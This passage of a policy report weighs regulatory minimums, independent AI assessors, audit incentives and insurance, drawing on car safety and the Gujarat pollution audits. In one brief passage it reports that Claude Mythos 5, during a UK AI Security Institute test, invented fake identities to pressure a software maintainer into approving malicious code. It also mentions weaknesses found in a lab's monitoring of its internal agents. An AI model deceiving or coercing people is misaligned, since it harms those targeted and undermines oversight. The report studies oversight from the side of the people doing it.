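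**A minimum of 0.9 for Tarn alone** lowers the product to 0.9, from a level that was already higher. Larkfield knows that Tarn must reach 0.9 even if Larkfield invests nothing. In that case, Tarn makes the whole investment and earns 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, which is still better than leaving the market. Larkfield earns 0.9 without investing, compared with 0.75 if it had gone on investing 0.5, so it invests nothing.

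If the law also sets a minimum of 0.6 for Larkfield, Larkfield does exactly that much. Tarn again adds 0.5, since that is still its most profitable choice, and the product reaches 1.1. Tarn's own minimum of 0.9 no longer has any effect.

| Minimum for Larkfield | Minimum for Tarn | Larkfield reaches | Final safety | Larkfield's profit | Tarn's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
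| None | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In the last row, a stricter minimum for Tarn makes the product safer and earns both companies more than they would make without regulation. They could not have reached this result by promising each other to invest more. Once Larkfield had reached 0.6, Tarn could earn 0.85 by stopping at 1.1 but only 0.84 by going on to 1.2. Larkfield would expect Tarn to stop early and would not invest the extra amount. A law lets each company rely on the other. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

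With these numbers, a minimum for Tarn alone backfires if it is between 0.75 and 1.0. Below 0.75, Larkfield earns more by investing as before. Above 1.0, any product that reaches the market must be safer than it would have been without the law. But if the minimum is above 4, at least one of the companies would lose money, so they sell nothing.

The split of revenue is fixed in the example, but in the paper the companies bargain over it after the regulator announces the minimums. Bargaining could help Tarn, which would demand more than 0.09. A larger share for Tarn also narrows the range of minimums that backfire. If Larkfield received only a tenth of the revenue, the range would be 0.95 to 1.0. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed split giving both companies a share, some weak minimum on the adapter backfires. In their worked example with bargaining, a minimum of 0.49 backfires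 in a market that would have reached 0.50 without it, so the loss is tiny. They also simulated a version in which companies choose performance as well as safety, and some weak minimums still backfired.

The model leaves out regulators' errors in measuring safety and their failures to enforce the minimum. It counts the losses of injured people only through what customers will pay for safety. It also leaves out Larkfield's rivals, so Tarn can't switch to Castell when Larkfield stops investing. Finally, the model assumes that Tarn can make up for anything Larkfield neglects. That is plausible for a hospital assistant that gives bad advice about drug doses, since Tarn can test and filter its answers. It is much less plausible for biological weapons, because someone planning an attack can use Lark-3 without going through Tarn.

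The paper is therefore mainly a warning against regulating only the companies that use AI in fields such as medicine or hiring. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois avoid this mistake by placing their duties on the company that trains the model. But the minimum of 0.6 works in the example because Larkfield cannot choose it, whereas developers choose most of their own safety commitments under those laws.

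### Minimums and ratings for cars

Cars have been subject to both mandatory standards and outside ratings for decades. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, sets minimum standards for every new car, and manufacturers must certify that their own cars comply. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by insurers, runs additional crash tests and rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Euro NCAP gives star ratings in Europe. A bad rating from IIHS or Euro NCAP does not stop a manufacturer from selling the car.

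NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that federal vehicle safety standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019 alone. The estimates draw on studies of how well each technology worked in real crashes. The journalist Christopher Jensen reported that NHTSA said no database holds enough information for an exact count.

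The standards may also get credit for equipment that manufacturers would have installed anyway. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) tried to separate voluntary installations from those due to the standards. It counted as voluntary the share of new cars that already had a technology just before NHTSA first proposed requiring it. If 30 percent had it then and all new cars had it later, the analysis attributed the other 70 percentage points to the standard.

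By this method, the legal requirements account for 63 percent of the $16.3 trillion in net benefits over 52 years, in 2019 dollars. The 860,000 deaths prevented probably include some prevented by voluntary equipment, since NHTSA reports the figure alongside benefits from both sources. The method probably gives the law too much credit where a technology would have kept spreading anyway, and may give it too little where early voluntary equipment did not meet the final standard. Some of the benefits also come from drivers, because far more of them now wear seat belts.

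The legal minimum for car safety rose as technology improved. Simons and colleagues estimate that safety equipment linked to the standards cost $352 per average passenger car in 1968 and $2,428 in 2019, after adjusting for inflation. In 2019, the benefits of this equipment were about 23 times its cost. A minimum for AI would also have to rise over time, and the car record suggests that raising it can remain worthwhile for decades.

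A voluntary threshold above the legal minimum can lead manufacturers to improve their designs, as IIHS crash ratings show. By 2012, nearly every car earned a good rating in IIHS's older frontal test, so it introduced a harder one. In the new test, a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph with only a quarter of its width, much as it might hit a tree or a pole. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), only about 10 percent of cars were rated good at first and 40 percent were rated poor. Although no law required cars to pass, manufacturers improved their designs, and roughly a decade later virtually every car IIHS tested was rated good.

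Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, checked whether small overlap ratings predicted driver deaths in real crashes. They divided driver deaths by the number of drivers in police-reported frontal crashes, and adjusted for each driver's age and sex, the type and weight of the vehicle, and the number of vehicles in the crash. Drivers of good-rated cars were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated cars. Crash records don't identify the kind of collision the test imitates, so the study covered all frontal crashes, and the effect in the relevant crashes is probably larger.

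An earlier IIHS study found a much larger difference for side impacts. Work Truck's *Vehicles With Good Side-Impact Safety Ratings Reduce Driver Risk* (2011) and Automotive Fleet report that the study included only vehicles with side airbags and adjusted for the driver's age and gender and the vehicle's type and weight.

| Rating, compared with poor | Lower risk of driver death in a frontal crash | Lower risk of driver death in a left-side crash |
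|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 5 percent, not statistically significant | 49 percent |
| Acceptable | 11 percent | 64 percent |
| Good | 12 percent | 70 percent |

In both tests, most of the benefit came from moving a car from poor to acceptable, and going from acceptable to good added much less. If AI safeguards follow the same pattern, a moderate minimum would secure most of the gain from a known safety measure. The higher threshold would then be most useful for drawing attention to dangers that the law does not yet cover.

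Lawmakers can also turn a voluntary threshold into a minimum. IIHS began rating the strength of car roofs in 2009, and between 2013 and 2017 federal regulators phased in a standard similar to its requirements for a good rating. By then, some manufacturers had already reinforced their roofs, which showed that the standard was achievable. IIHS (2025) reports that drivers of cars with a good roof-strength rating have a 34 percent lower risk of death or serious injury in a rollover than drivers of cars with a poor one.

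IIHS can publish crash-test ratings but cannot make manufacturers fix their cars, and its ratings did not remove the weakest cars from the market. When IIHS (2023) published driver death rates that July, many of the worst performers lacked a good rating in at least one crash test, and crash avoidance systems were optional on nearly all of them. The Dodge Challenger, for example, had only a marginal rating for the 2012 frontal test.

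But a car's death rate can reflect how people drive it as well as how it is designed. Carrier Management (2026) reports IIHS's view that driver behavior most likely explains why ordinary cars have lower death rates than sports and muscle cars. Teoh and Monfort reduced this problem by counting deaths per crash and adjusting for age and sex, but careful drivers may still be more likely to choose highly rated cars.

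IIHS ratings also differ from the AI certificates in most proposals. IIHS can rate a car without an application from the manufacturer, and it publishes bad results as well as good ones. Under voluntary certification, Dunmore could decline to apply, or drop out after failing, and customers might never learn why it had no certificate. The success of IIHS is therefore better evidence for independent published ratings than for certificates that developers apply for.

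### Why cars are easier to measure

Jensen reports nearly 2.1 million American traffic deaths between 1968 and 2015. With so many crashes, researchers can compare safer and less safe designs. Even so, Teoh and Monfort, using data from 2012 to 2020, could not confirm that cars rated marginal were safer in frontal crashes than those rated poor. No AI certifier has nearly this much data on catastrophes.

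A car also changes little after it leaves the factory, so the researchers could use identification numbers to match crashed vehicles to the ratings for their make, series and model year. With a frequently updated AI model, an investigator might not know which version a customer was using when something went wrong. And unlike a tree that a car hits, a criminal can read Northgate's test report and try the methods that Northgate left out, so a model could keep the same score while becoming easier to misuse.

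These problems are much smaller for common AI harms. If certified and uncertified AI hospital assistants gave advice on millions of prescriptions, researchers could compare their rates of dangerous errors much as IIHS compares deaths. They would need to know how often people used each kind and what harm followed. Before deciding how high to set a minimum, a legislature could require companies to record both.

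## Who chooses and pays the certifier

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) can rate a car poor without losing a customer, because insurers rather than manufacturers fund its tests. Under most proposals for certifying AI, the certifier has less freedom to give a poor rating, because the developer chooses it, pays it and can hire a different one the next year.

### Four kinds of independence

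People often call an assessor independent simply because it is a separate organization from the company it assesses. Whether it can afford to deliver bad news depends on the answers to four questions:

- Who selects the assessor?
- Who pays it?
- Who can end its contract?
- Who controls what it publishes?

An assessor can be independent in one of these ways and dependent in another. If a state agency assigns Northgate to test Lark-3 but leaves Larkfield to pay the bill, Larkfield can't choose a more lenient certifier, but it can delay payment while the two argue over a draft. If a charity pays, Larkfield may still decide whether to invite Northgate back for the next model. If Larkfield can edit the report, the public may never hear about a serious flaw that Northgate finds.

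The small number of frontier developers makes the ordinary conflict of interest worse. Suppose Northgate, a certifier, has five clients, each paying $4 million a year. If it refuses to certify Lark-3 and Larkfield leaves, Northgate loses a fifth of its revenue. An accounting firm with 500 equal clients would lose 0.2 percent if one left. A developer also has more to gain from a lenient certifier if the certificate gives it strong protection in court.

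### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on the effects of changing an assessor's incentives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme has required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

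The scheme required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors that filed false reports. But plants still chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

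Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly put 233 plants under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

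- **Selection.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- **Payment.** A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Bonuses.** In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

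Late in the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors, to check the accuracy of ordinary audits. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors had reported that 93 percent of those plants were within the legal limit and that 73 percent of the plants were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent above the limit. Many auditors seem to have made up numbers low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious.

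Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal under the old rules and about 5 percent under the new ones, a fall of roughly 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. So the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

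About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution.

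The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts. Honest audits changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on the results. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

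Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Auditors at plants under the old rules also became more accurate after a recent back-check, apparently because they realized that engineers might check them there too. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that the engineers doing the back-checks might eventually collude with auditors.

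Under strong assumptions, the researchers tentatively put the new system's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300. Gujarat's regulator changed its rules in response to the experiment. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the study, the regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also credits the experiment with prompting the reform.

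### What would carry over to AI

Paying assessors a fixed fee from a central pool would be easy to copy. The main difficulty is setting the fee, because the cost of assessing a frontier model varies more than the cost of sampling wastewater, and an assessor on a flat fee could save money by testing less. The Gujarat program addressed that problem by rechecking the assessors' work.

Random assignment is harder with few qualified assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. If only three firms were qualified to assess frontier models, Larkfield would soon know all of them and might be negotiating with one over other work. An assessor also needs time to learn how a developer operates. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work. A single three-year term, which Larkfield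 could neither cut short nor renew, would give Northgate time to learn without giving it a reason to please Larkfield.

Back-checks would work well for compliance audits, because a second team could read the same test logs and see whether Larkfield had done its two weeks of testing. If five developers are each assessed once a year, rechecking 20 percent of the assessments would mean only one recheck a year, so the state might as well recheck all five.

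Back-checks are much less useful for judging adequacy. Two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers. Northgate and Pellworth, however, reached opposite results on Lark-3 because they used different tests, not because either was dishonest. A bonus for matching the second opinion would reward assessors for using conventional methods and could penalize an assessor that found a danger everyone else had missed.

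A better check might be to plant a flaw. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which the person commissioning an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Officials could have engineers hide a known weakness in a test copy of Lark-3 and see whether Northgate finds it. This would measure Northgate's effort and skill without anyone needing to know the model's true level of risk, but only for the kinds of weakness that officials thought to plant.

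The experiment's result on penalties applies to AI too. Plants cleaned up when an honest report could get their electricity cut off. In Illinois, a fully independent auditor would give officials better information about a developer, but the developer might still decide that fixing a problem would cost more than the $1 million fine.

### Credit ratings and shopping for a result

Rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower will fail to repay investors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the company selling a bond or similar security usually chose and paid the agency that graded it. A seller could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and then pay for the most favorable rating, a practice called rating shopping.

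Duflo and colleagues describe two studies that point to bias in credit ratings. One examined a single agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, securities built from bundles of loans or other debts. The agency's monitoring team judged these securities more accurately than the team that dealt with customers, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The other study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Different methods could explain why the two agencies disagree, but they less easily explain why the disagreement grows when more money is involved.

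Shopping among certifiers can inflate results even if every certifier is honest. Suppose Lark-3 deserves to fail, and each of three certifiers independently has a 20 percent chance of passing it by mistake. If Larkfield can use only one, it has a 20 percent chance of getting a certificate. If it can try all three and publish only the best result, its chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. A law could prevent this by requiring developers to register each assessment before it starts and publish every result.

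In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with rating agencies that required sellers to pay upfront, so an agency no longer lost its fee when a seller disliked its opinion. But sellers could still choose which agencies to approach, so an agency known for strictness could still lose future work.

The rating agencies were few and well known, so in theory they had valuable reputations to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can keep auditors honest in a concentrated market, but conclude from recent American history that it is not enough without oversight. Reputation would probably be an even weaker check on AI certifiers, because catastrophes are much rarer than bond defaults and would expose bad certifications less often.

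Besides having conflicts of interest, the credit rating agencies failed to keep up with the risks of new kinds of securities, and paying them differently would not necessarily have fixed that failure. An AI regulator needs a reason to keep improving its tests as well as a reason to report the results honestly.

### Paying private regulators to stay alert

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, studied how government could provide that reason in a regulatory market like the one Hadfield and Clark proposed. The players in their model are private regulators and AI companies. Government sets the regulators' payments and requires every company to use a regulator, but is not itself a player.

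Each regulator first decides whether to pay for good tests, which catch an unsafe company 60 percent of the time in the main example. Without them, it catches nobody. AI companies see what their regulator has chosen and then race each other to bring a new capability to market. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster, and if caught, it must slow to half the speed of a safe company. Some companies are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are safe only when they can see that their regulator has good tests.

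The researchers compared two ways of paying regulators. Under **bounty incentives**, the government pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. Under **vigilant incentives**, the government pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that fails to catch an unsafe company. The table gives a regulator's profit in millions of dollars, assuming good tests cost an extra $1 million and the government payment is $1.2 million.

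| How companies behave | Bounty, good tests | Bounty, no tests | Vigilant, good tests | Vigilant, no tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator has good tests | −1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties can make good testing unprofitable, even though they look efficient because the government pays only for results. In the bottom row, a regulator with good tests deters companies from unsafe behavior, so it catches nobody and loses $1 million. It would do better financially by dropping the tests, but the companies would then become unsafe. Under vigilant incentives, the same regulator keeps its payment for deterring them and makes $200,000, while a regulator without tests has to return the payment.

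More generally, let *c* be the extra cost of good tests and *p* the chance that a careless regulator still catches an unsafe company. A vigilant payment works in the bottom row if it exceeds *c*/(1 − *p*²). *p* is squared because companies race in pairs, and the regulator keeps its money only if it catches both.

Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that copied their more successful peers and occasionally tried something new. They focused on cases where safety would benefit society but companies gained by being unsafe. Bounties made almost no difference. Vigilant incentives led many regulators to invest in good tests and made companies safer, but did not eliminate unsafe behavior. The table helps explain why unsafe behavior persisted. Once every company is always safe, a regulator earns more by dropping its tests, which lets unsafe companies return. If companies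 stay unsafe whatever the regulator does, neither kind of payment at this level covers the cost of testing.

Vigilant incentives depend on government discovering what the regulator missed, and the model assumes it always does. If government rechecked only one case in five, as in Gujarat, a careless regulator would usually keep its payment, and that payment would have to exceed $5 million to make $1 million of good testing worthwhile. With only a few developers, rechecking every case would probably be cheaper. Bova and colleagues accept that government would need its own staff who understood the newest systems and could monitor companies independently.

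In the model, the government also pays the regulators. The researchers expect that if developers paid market prices instead, they would pay more to regulators they thought would judge them favorably. The results therefore provide little support for a market where the developer chooses and pays the regulator.

They also compared the regulatory market with a government agency that did the testing itself and caught unsafe companies just as often as the private regulators did. The agency reduced unsafe behavior more, but it also slowed companies down where the risks were low enough that society would have preferred speed. Private regulators did better overall when nobody knew how large the risks were, because those regulators stopped investing where testing could not deter anyone.

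But in the model, overregulation matters much less when a disaster, such as a biological attack, would do great harm to people outside the companies. The model's main argument for preferring private regulators to an agency is therefore much weaker for catastrophic risks, unless the private regulators are much better at finding problems.

### Current arrangements for AI

California's SB 813 deals with payment more carefully than with selection. An independent verification organization (IVO) may accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. The state must also consider whether the IVO reaches its conclusions free of the company's control, and every IVO must report funding changes that bear on its independence. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, also became law and has its own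 independence standards.

The ban on result-based fees removes the crudest incentive by preventing Larkfield from offering Northgate $5 million for a pass and $1 million for a fail. But Larkfield can still pay $5 million for an honest fail and hire Pellworth next time. A market rate doesn't guarantee good work either. In Gujarat, the market price of an audit was well below the cost of doing one properly, because many plants wanted only a report saying they had passed. California's agency could use its criteria for IVOs to ask for longer contracts and a right to publish.

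An assessor can refuse payment and still depend on the developer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was in this position in 2026, when OpenAI invited it to investigate how agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR charged no fee but accepted about $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models. OpenAI also decided which dates the investigation would cover. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, points out that the analysis used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

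The credits differ from a fee because METR spent them on the investigation and could not keep them as profit. The invitation was probably a stronger source of pressure. METR acknowledges that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says this concern influenced some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

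OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description, and it said OpenAI had not, apart from the redactions marked in the text. This protection is useful because readers at least know where something is missing. OpenAI also improved the investigation by inviting the investigators back twice and giving them more data after they pointed out gaps, though it was under no obligation to do so.

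| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who can end the work | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gujarat audit | Plant | Plant | Plant | Auditor reports to plant and regulator |
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central pool | Not the plant | Auditor reports to plant and regulator |
| METR investigation | OpenAI | No fee, but OpenAI gave credits | OpenAI, by withdrawing access | METR, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
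| IVO under SB 813 | Developer | Developer, at market rates | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies. Anthropic then worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up a full-service evaluation practice, which Kalkar and colleagues cite as an example of developers commissioning and paying for their own evaluations. They warn that such paid work can create conflicts of interest, and that evaluators who depend on an invitation may face limits on what they can report. They add that disputes over publishing findings already threaten the independence of the evaluators placed inside companies.

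Accenture's size could help, because a large consulting firm can survive losing one evaluation client more easily than a start-up can. But a firm that also earns money by helping businesses adopt a developer's models has a second reason to stay on good terms with that developer. A rule covering only the evaluation fee would not address this. The practice would be more convincing if Accenture disclosed all its income connected with Anthropic and could publish its findings without Anthropic's approval.

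Anthropic has itself proposed a law that would give evaluators some independence from the developers they review. Under its June 2026 framework, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an evaluator could have no financial interest in the developer and would have to publish a review of the developer's latest risk report. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish almost anything, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review. That is much more freedom than METR had. The developer would still hire the evaluator, though, so an evaluator that used this freedom might not be hired again.

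The White House Accord leaves the choice with developers too, since the six companies agreed to hire their own auditors.

### Pooled funds and public assignment

Under a pooled fund, each developer pays a levy and the fund pays the assessors, so no developer pays its own assessor directly. New York already makes large developers share the running costs of its AI office, so such a levy has a precedent. If an assessment and a full recheck cost $15 million, a flat charge would take 3 percent of revenue from a developer earning $500 million, but 0.03 percent from one earning $50 billion. A levy based on revenue would be fairer. The largest developer would contribute the most, but it could not threaten to withhold the money because the law would set the amount.

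A voluntary fund would be much weaker, because a developer could stop contributing after a bad report. Kalkar and colleagues ask how IVOs can be financially independent without burdening taxpayers, and treat collecting the money and distributing it as separate problems. Distributing it is harder, because if Larkfield still chooses its assessor, Northgate still wins work by being lenient, even if the fund pays. Duflo and colleagues made the same point about Gujarat, where plants could still have shopped for a friendly auditor if auditors had been paid centrally but not assigned at random.

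To stop developers from choosing lenient assessors, a public body would have to assign them. It could choose at random from assessors with the right skills and no conflict of interest, and only it could dismiss them. This would remove some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark wanted, because assessors could no longer attract developers by being cheaper or quicker. They could compete on accuracy if the public body gave more work to those that found more of the flaws planted to test them.

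Officials who assign assessors might favor one with political connections, or give a developer they dislike an unusually hostile one. A lottery would limit this, though officials would still decide who could enter it. Assessors might also go easy on a developer because they hope to work there later. A state could bar them from taking a job with a company for a year or two after assessing it. Even with these problems, public assignment addresses the incentive that California's rule leaves in place, and Gujarat's experience suggests that a government can run such a system.

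### Mandatory insurance

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law and AI republished, rejects IVOs that developers choose and pay. It proposes that government require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that was too lenient with a developer would have to pay claims from people the developer's models harmed, whereas a lenient certifier would still keep its fee.

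An insurer would want to know how risky Lark-3 was before setting a price. It could send its own testers, charge Larkfield less if it had good safeguards, or refuse to cover the model until Larkfield fixed a flaw. Larkfield would still choose and pay the insurer, but the insurer would lose money if it won customers by underestimating their risks.

The effect of insurance on safety would depend heavily on how much cover the law required. If Larkfield had to insure against the full cost of a $100 billion attack and premiums matched expected claims, it would buy the $40 million of monitoring from the earlier example, because its premium would fall by more than that. With only $10 billion of cover, the saving would be too small. Insurance also does little for safety if victims can't win in court, because the insurer then has few claims to pay.

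The main objection is that insurers can't yet price the largest risks. Fifty developer-years without a biological attack would be consistent with any yearly risk up to about 6 percent. A 6 percent risk implies a premium of $600 million a year for $10 billion of cover, while a risk of one in 10,000 implies $1 million. An insurer facing that range might refuse to sell, charge a price that only the richest developers could afford, or exclude catastrophes from the policy. If the law required insurance to release a model, insurers would in effect use estimates that nobody could check to decide which companies could stay in business.

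An insurer's incentives are also weaker for rare disasters. If the true risk is one in 500 a year, an insurer that charges half the right premium will probably make money for a long time. When the attack comes, the claims may exceed everything the insurer owns, so it faces the same limit on its losses that made the developer careless. Government would have to make insurers hold enough money in reserve, which would require its own estimate of the risk.

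These objections are much weaker for common harms, such as an AI agent leaking customers' data or a hospital assistant recommending the wrong dose. Insurers could learn from thousands of claims and compare developers. AIUC already sells insurance for AI agents. A legislature could require insurance for harms like these first, and use a levy and assigned assessors for biological weapons and other catastrophes until insurers could price them credibly.

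## Who has the expertise and access to judge a model

Assigning assessors or requiring insurance helps only if someone can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Supporters of private certification often argue that government cannot keep pace with AI and that private bodies can. Their argument depends on four claims:

- Public agencies lack the staff to judge frontier models.
- Private assessors have the skill.
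- Developers give those assessors enough access.
- Tests exist that can show whether a model meets a threshold.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. Northgate, the invented certifier, could employ the best virologists in the country and still learn little if Larkfield showed them only the public version of Lark-3.

### Government testers

The main American testing body is small and has no settled leadership. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, gets $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though most proposals use the old name. The government hired and fired one director within days in April. The next, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and the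 head of CAISI's parent institute took over temporarily, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In November the center still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its evaluations. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The UK AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's, and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. When the UK and US governments set up these bodies, neither gave its testers the power to demand access to a model or stop its release, so both bodies have depended on developers' cooperation.

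CAISI lacks capacity, but the example of Britain's institute suggests that Congress could largely fix this with more money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to put CAISI into law and authorize its funding. The draft Great American AI Act implies funding of about $100 million a year, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an Institute for Security and Technology analysis of OpenAI's proposed federal rules.

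Khan also questions whether the work needs private assessors. Governments usually license them when there are too many assessments for officials to do, as the federal government does for cloud computing services. But there are only about five frontier developers, so Khan argues that a public assessor could be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. It would also have easier access to the classified knowledge about weapons that only government holds.

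A public assessor would probably need only dozens or low hundreds of people. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, studied Anthropic this autumn with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Repeating that work at five developers twice a year would take between five and six full-time people. The total would be higher because METR was studying only one question, and a public assessor would also need specialists in biology, cyberattacks and security.

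Hiring those people is the harder problem. AI companies pay much more than government, and Khan points out that special hiring rules would speed up recruitment but not close the pay gap. Most qualified candidates have worked at the companies they would be judging, so the agency would need conflict-of-interest rules. Staff would also need security clearances, and other agencies would need a way to share classified data with them. Khan warns that new agencies often fail when they have to build several unfamiliar functions at once, and accepts that a mix of public and private assessors may make sense if the number of models grows.

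OpenAI's blueprint would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. Understaffing could therefore allow models to be released before CAISI has finished evaluating them, which can be worse than a delay. If five companies finished models in the same month, CAISI would have less time to evaluate each one.

### Private assessors

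There is good evidence that some private assessors are highly skilled. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, with questions too coarse to reveal much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence, including its own tests.

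A certification system needs this kind of criticism. The reviewer published a judgment that the conclusion was probably right but the argument did not establish it. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, also spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, though METR has not verified this.

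However, few organizations have shown this level of skill. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Hadfield, co-author of the regulatory markets proposal, names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as sources of the strongest independent work. Hadfield describes them as small outfits that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. In DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, the British government lists quality, skills and access to information among the main problems in the country's market for private assessment. If a state licensed ten assessors next year, most of them would probably be much less capable than METR.

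Government agencies can have this expertise too. METR's researchers could do the same work for an agency that paid them enough and let them publish. Government testers also make important findings. Bot Mutiny reports that during a UK AI Security Institute test, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm, but the episode shows that government testers also need to be good at containing the models they test.

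### How much an assessor needs to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, the assessor mostly has black-box access, which means sending questions to a model and studying the answers. Higher levels add gray-box access, which reveals some of the model's internal workings, and then white-box access, which reveals all of them. The assessor also sees more of the company at higher levels.

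| Level | Typical work | What it could catch | What it could miss | Ready when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | A few weeks to a few months of black-box testing, some private documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in policy | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | Now |
| 2: Moderate | Months of gray-box testing, internal records, interviews across the company | Careless safety work; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas the assessor did not sample; hidden training runs | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
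| 3: High | Several years of monitoring with white-box access | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4: Very high | Continuous checks, including of computer hardware, by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Perhaps late 2027 |

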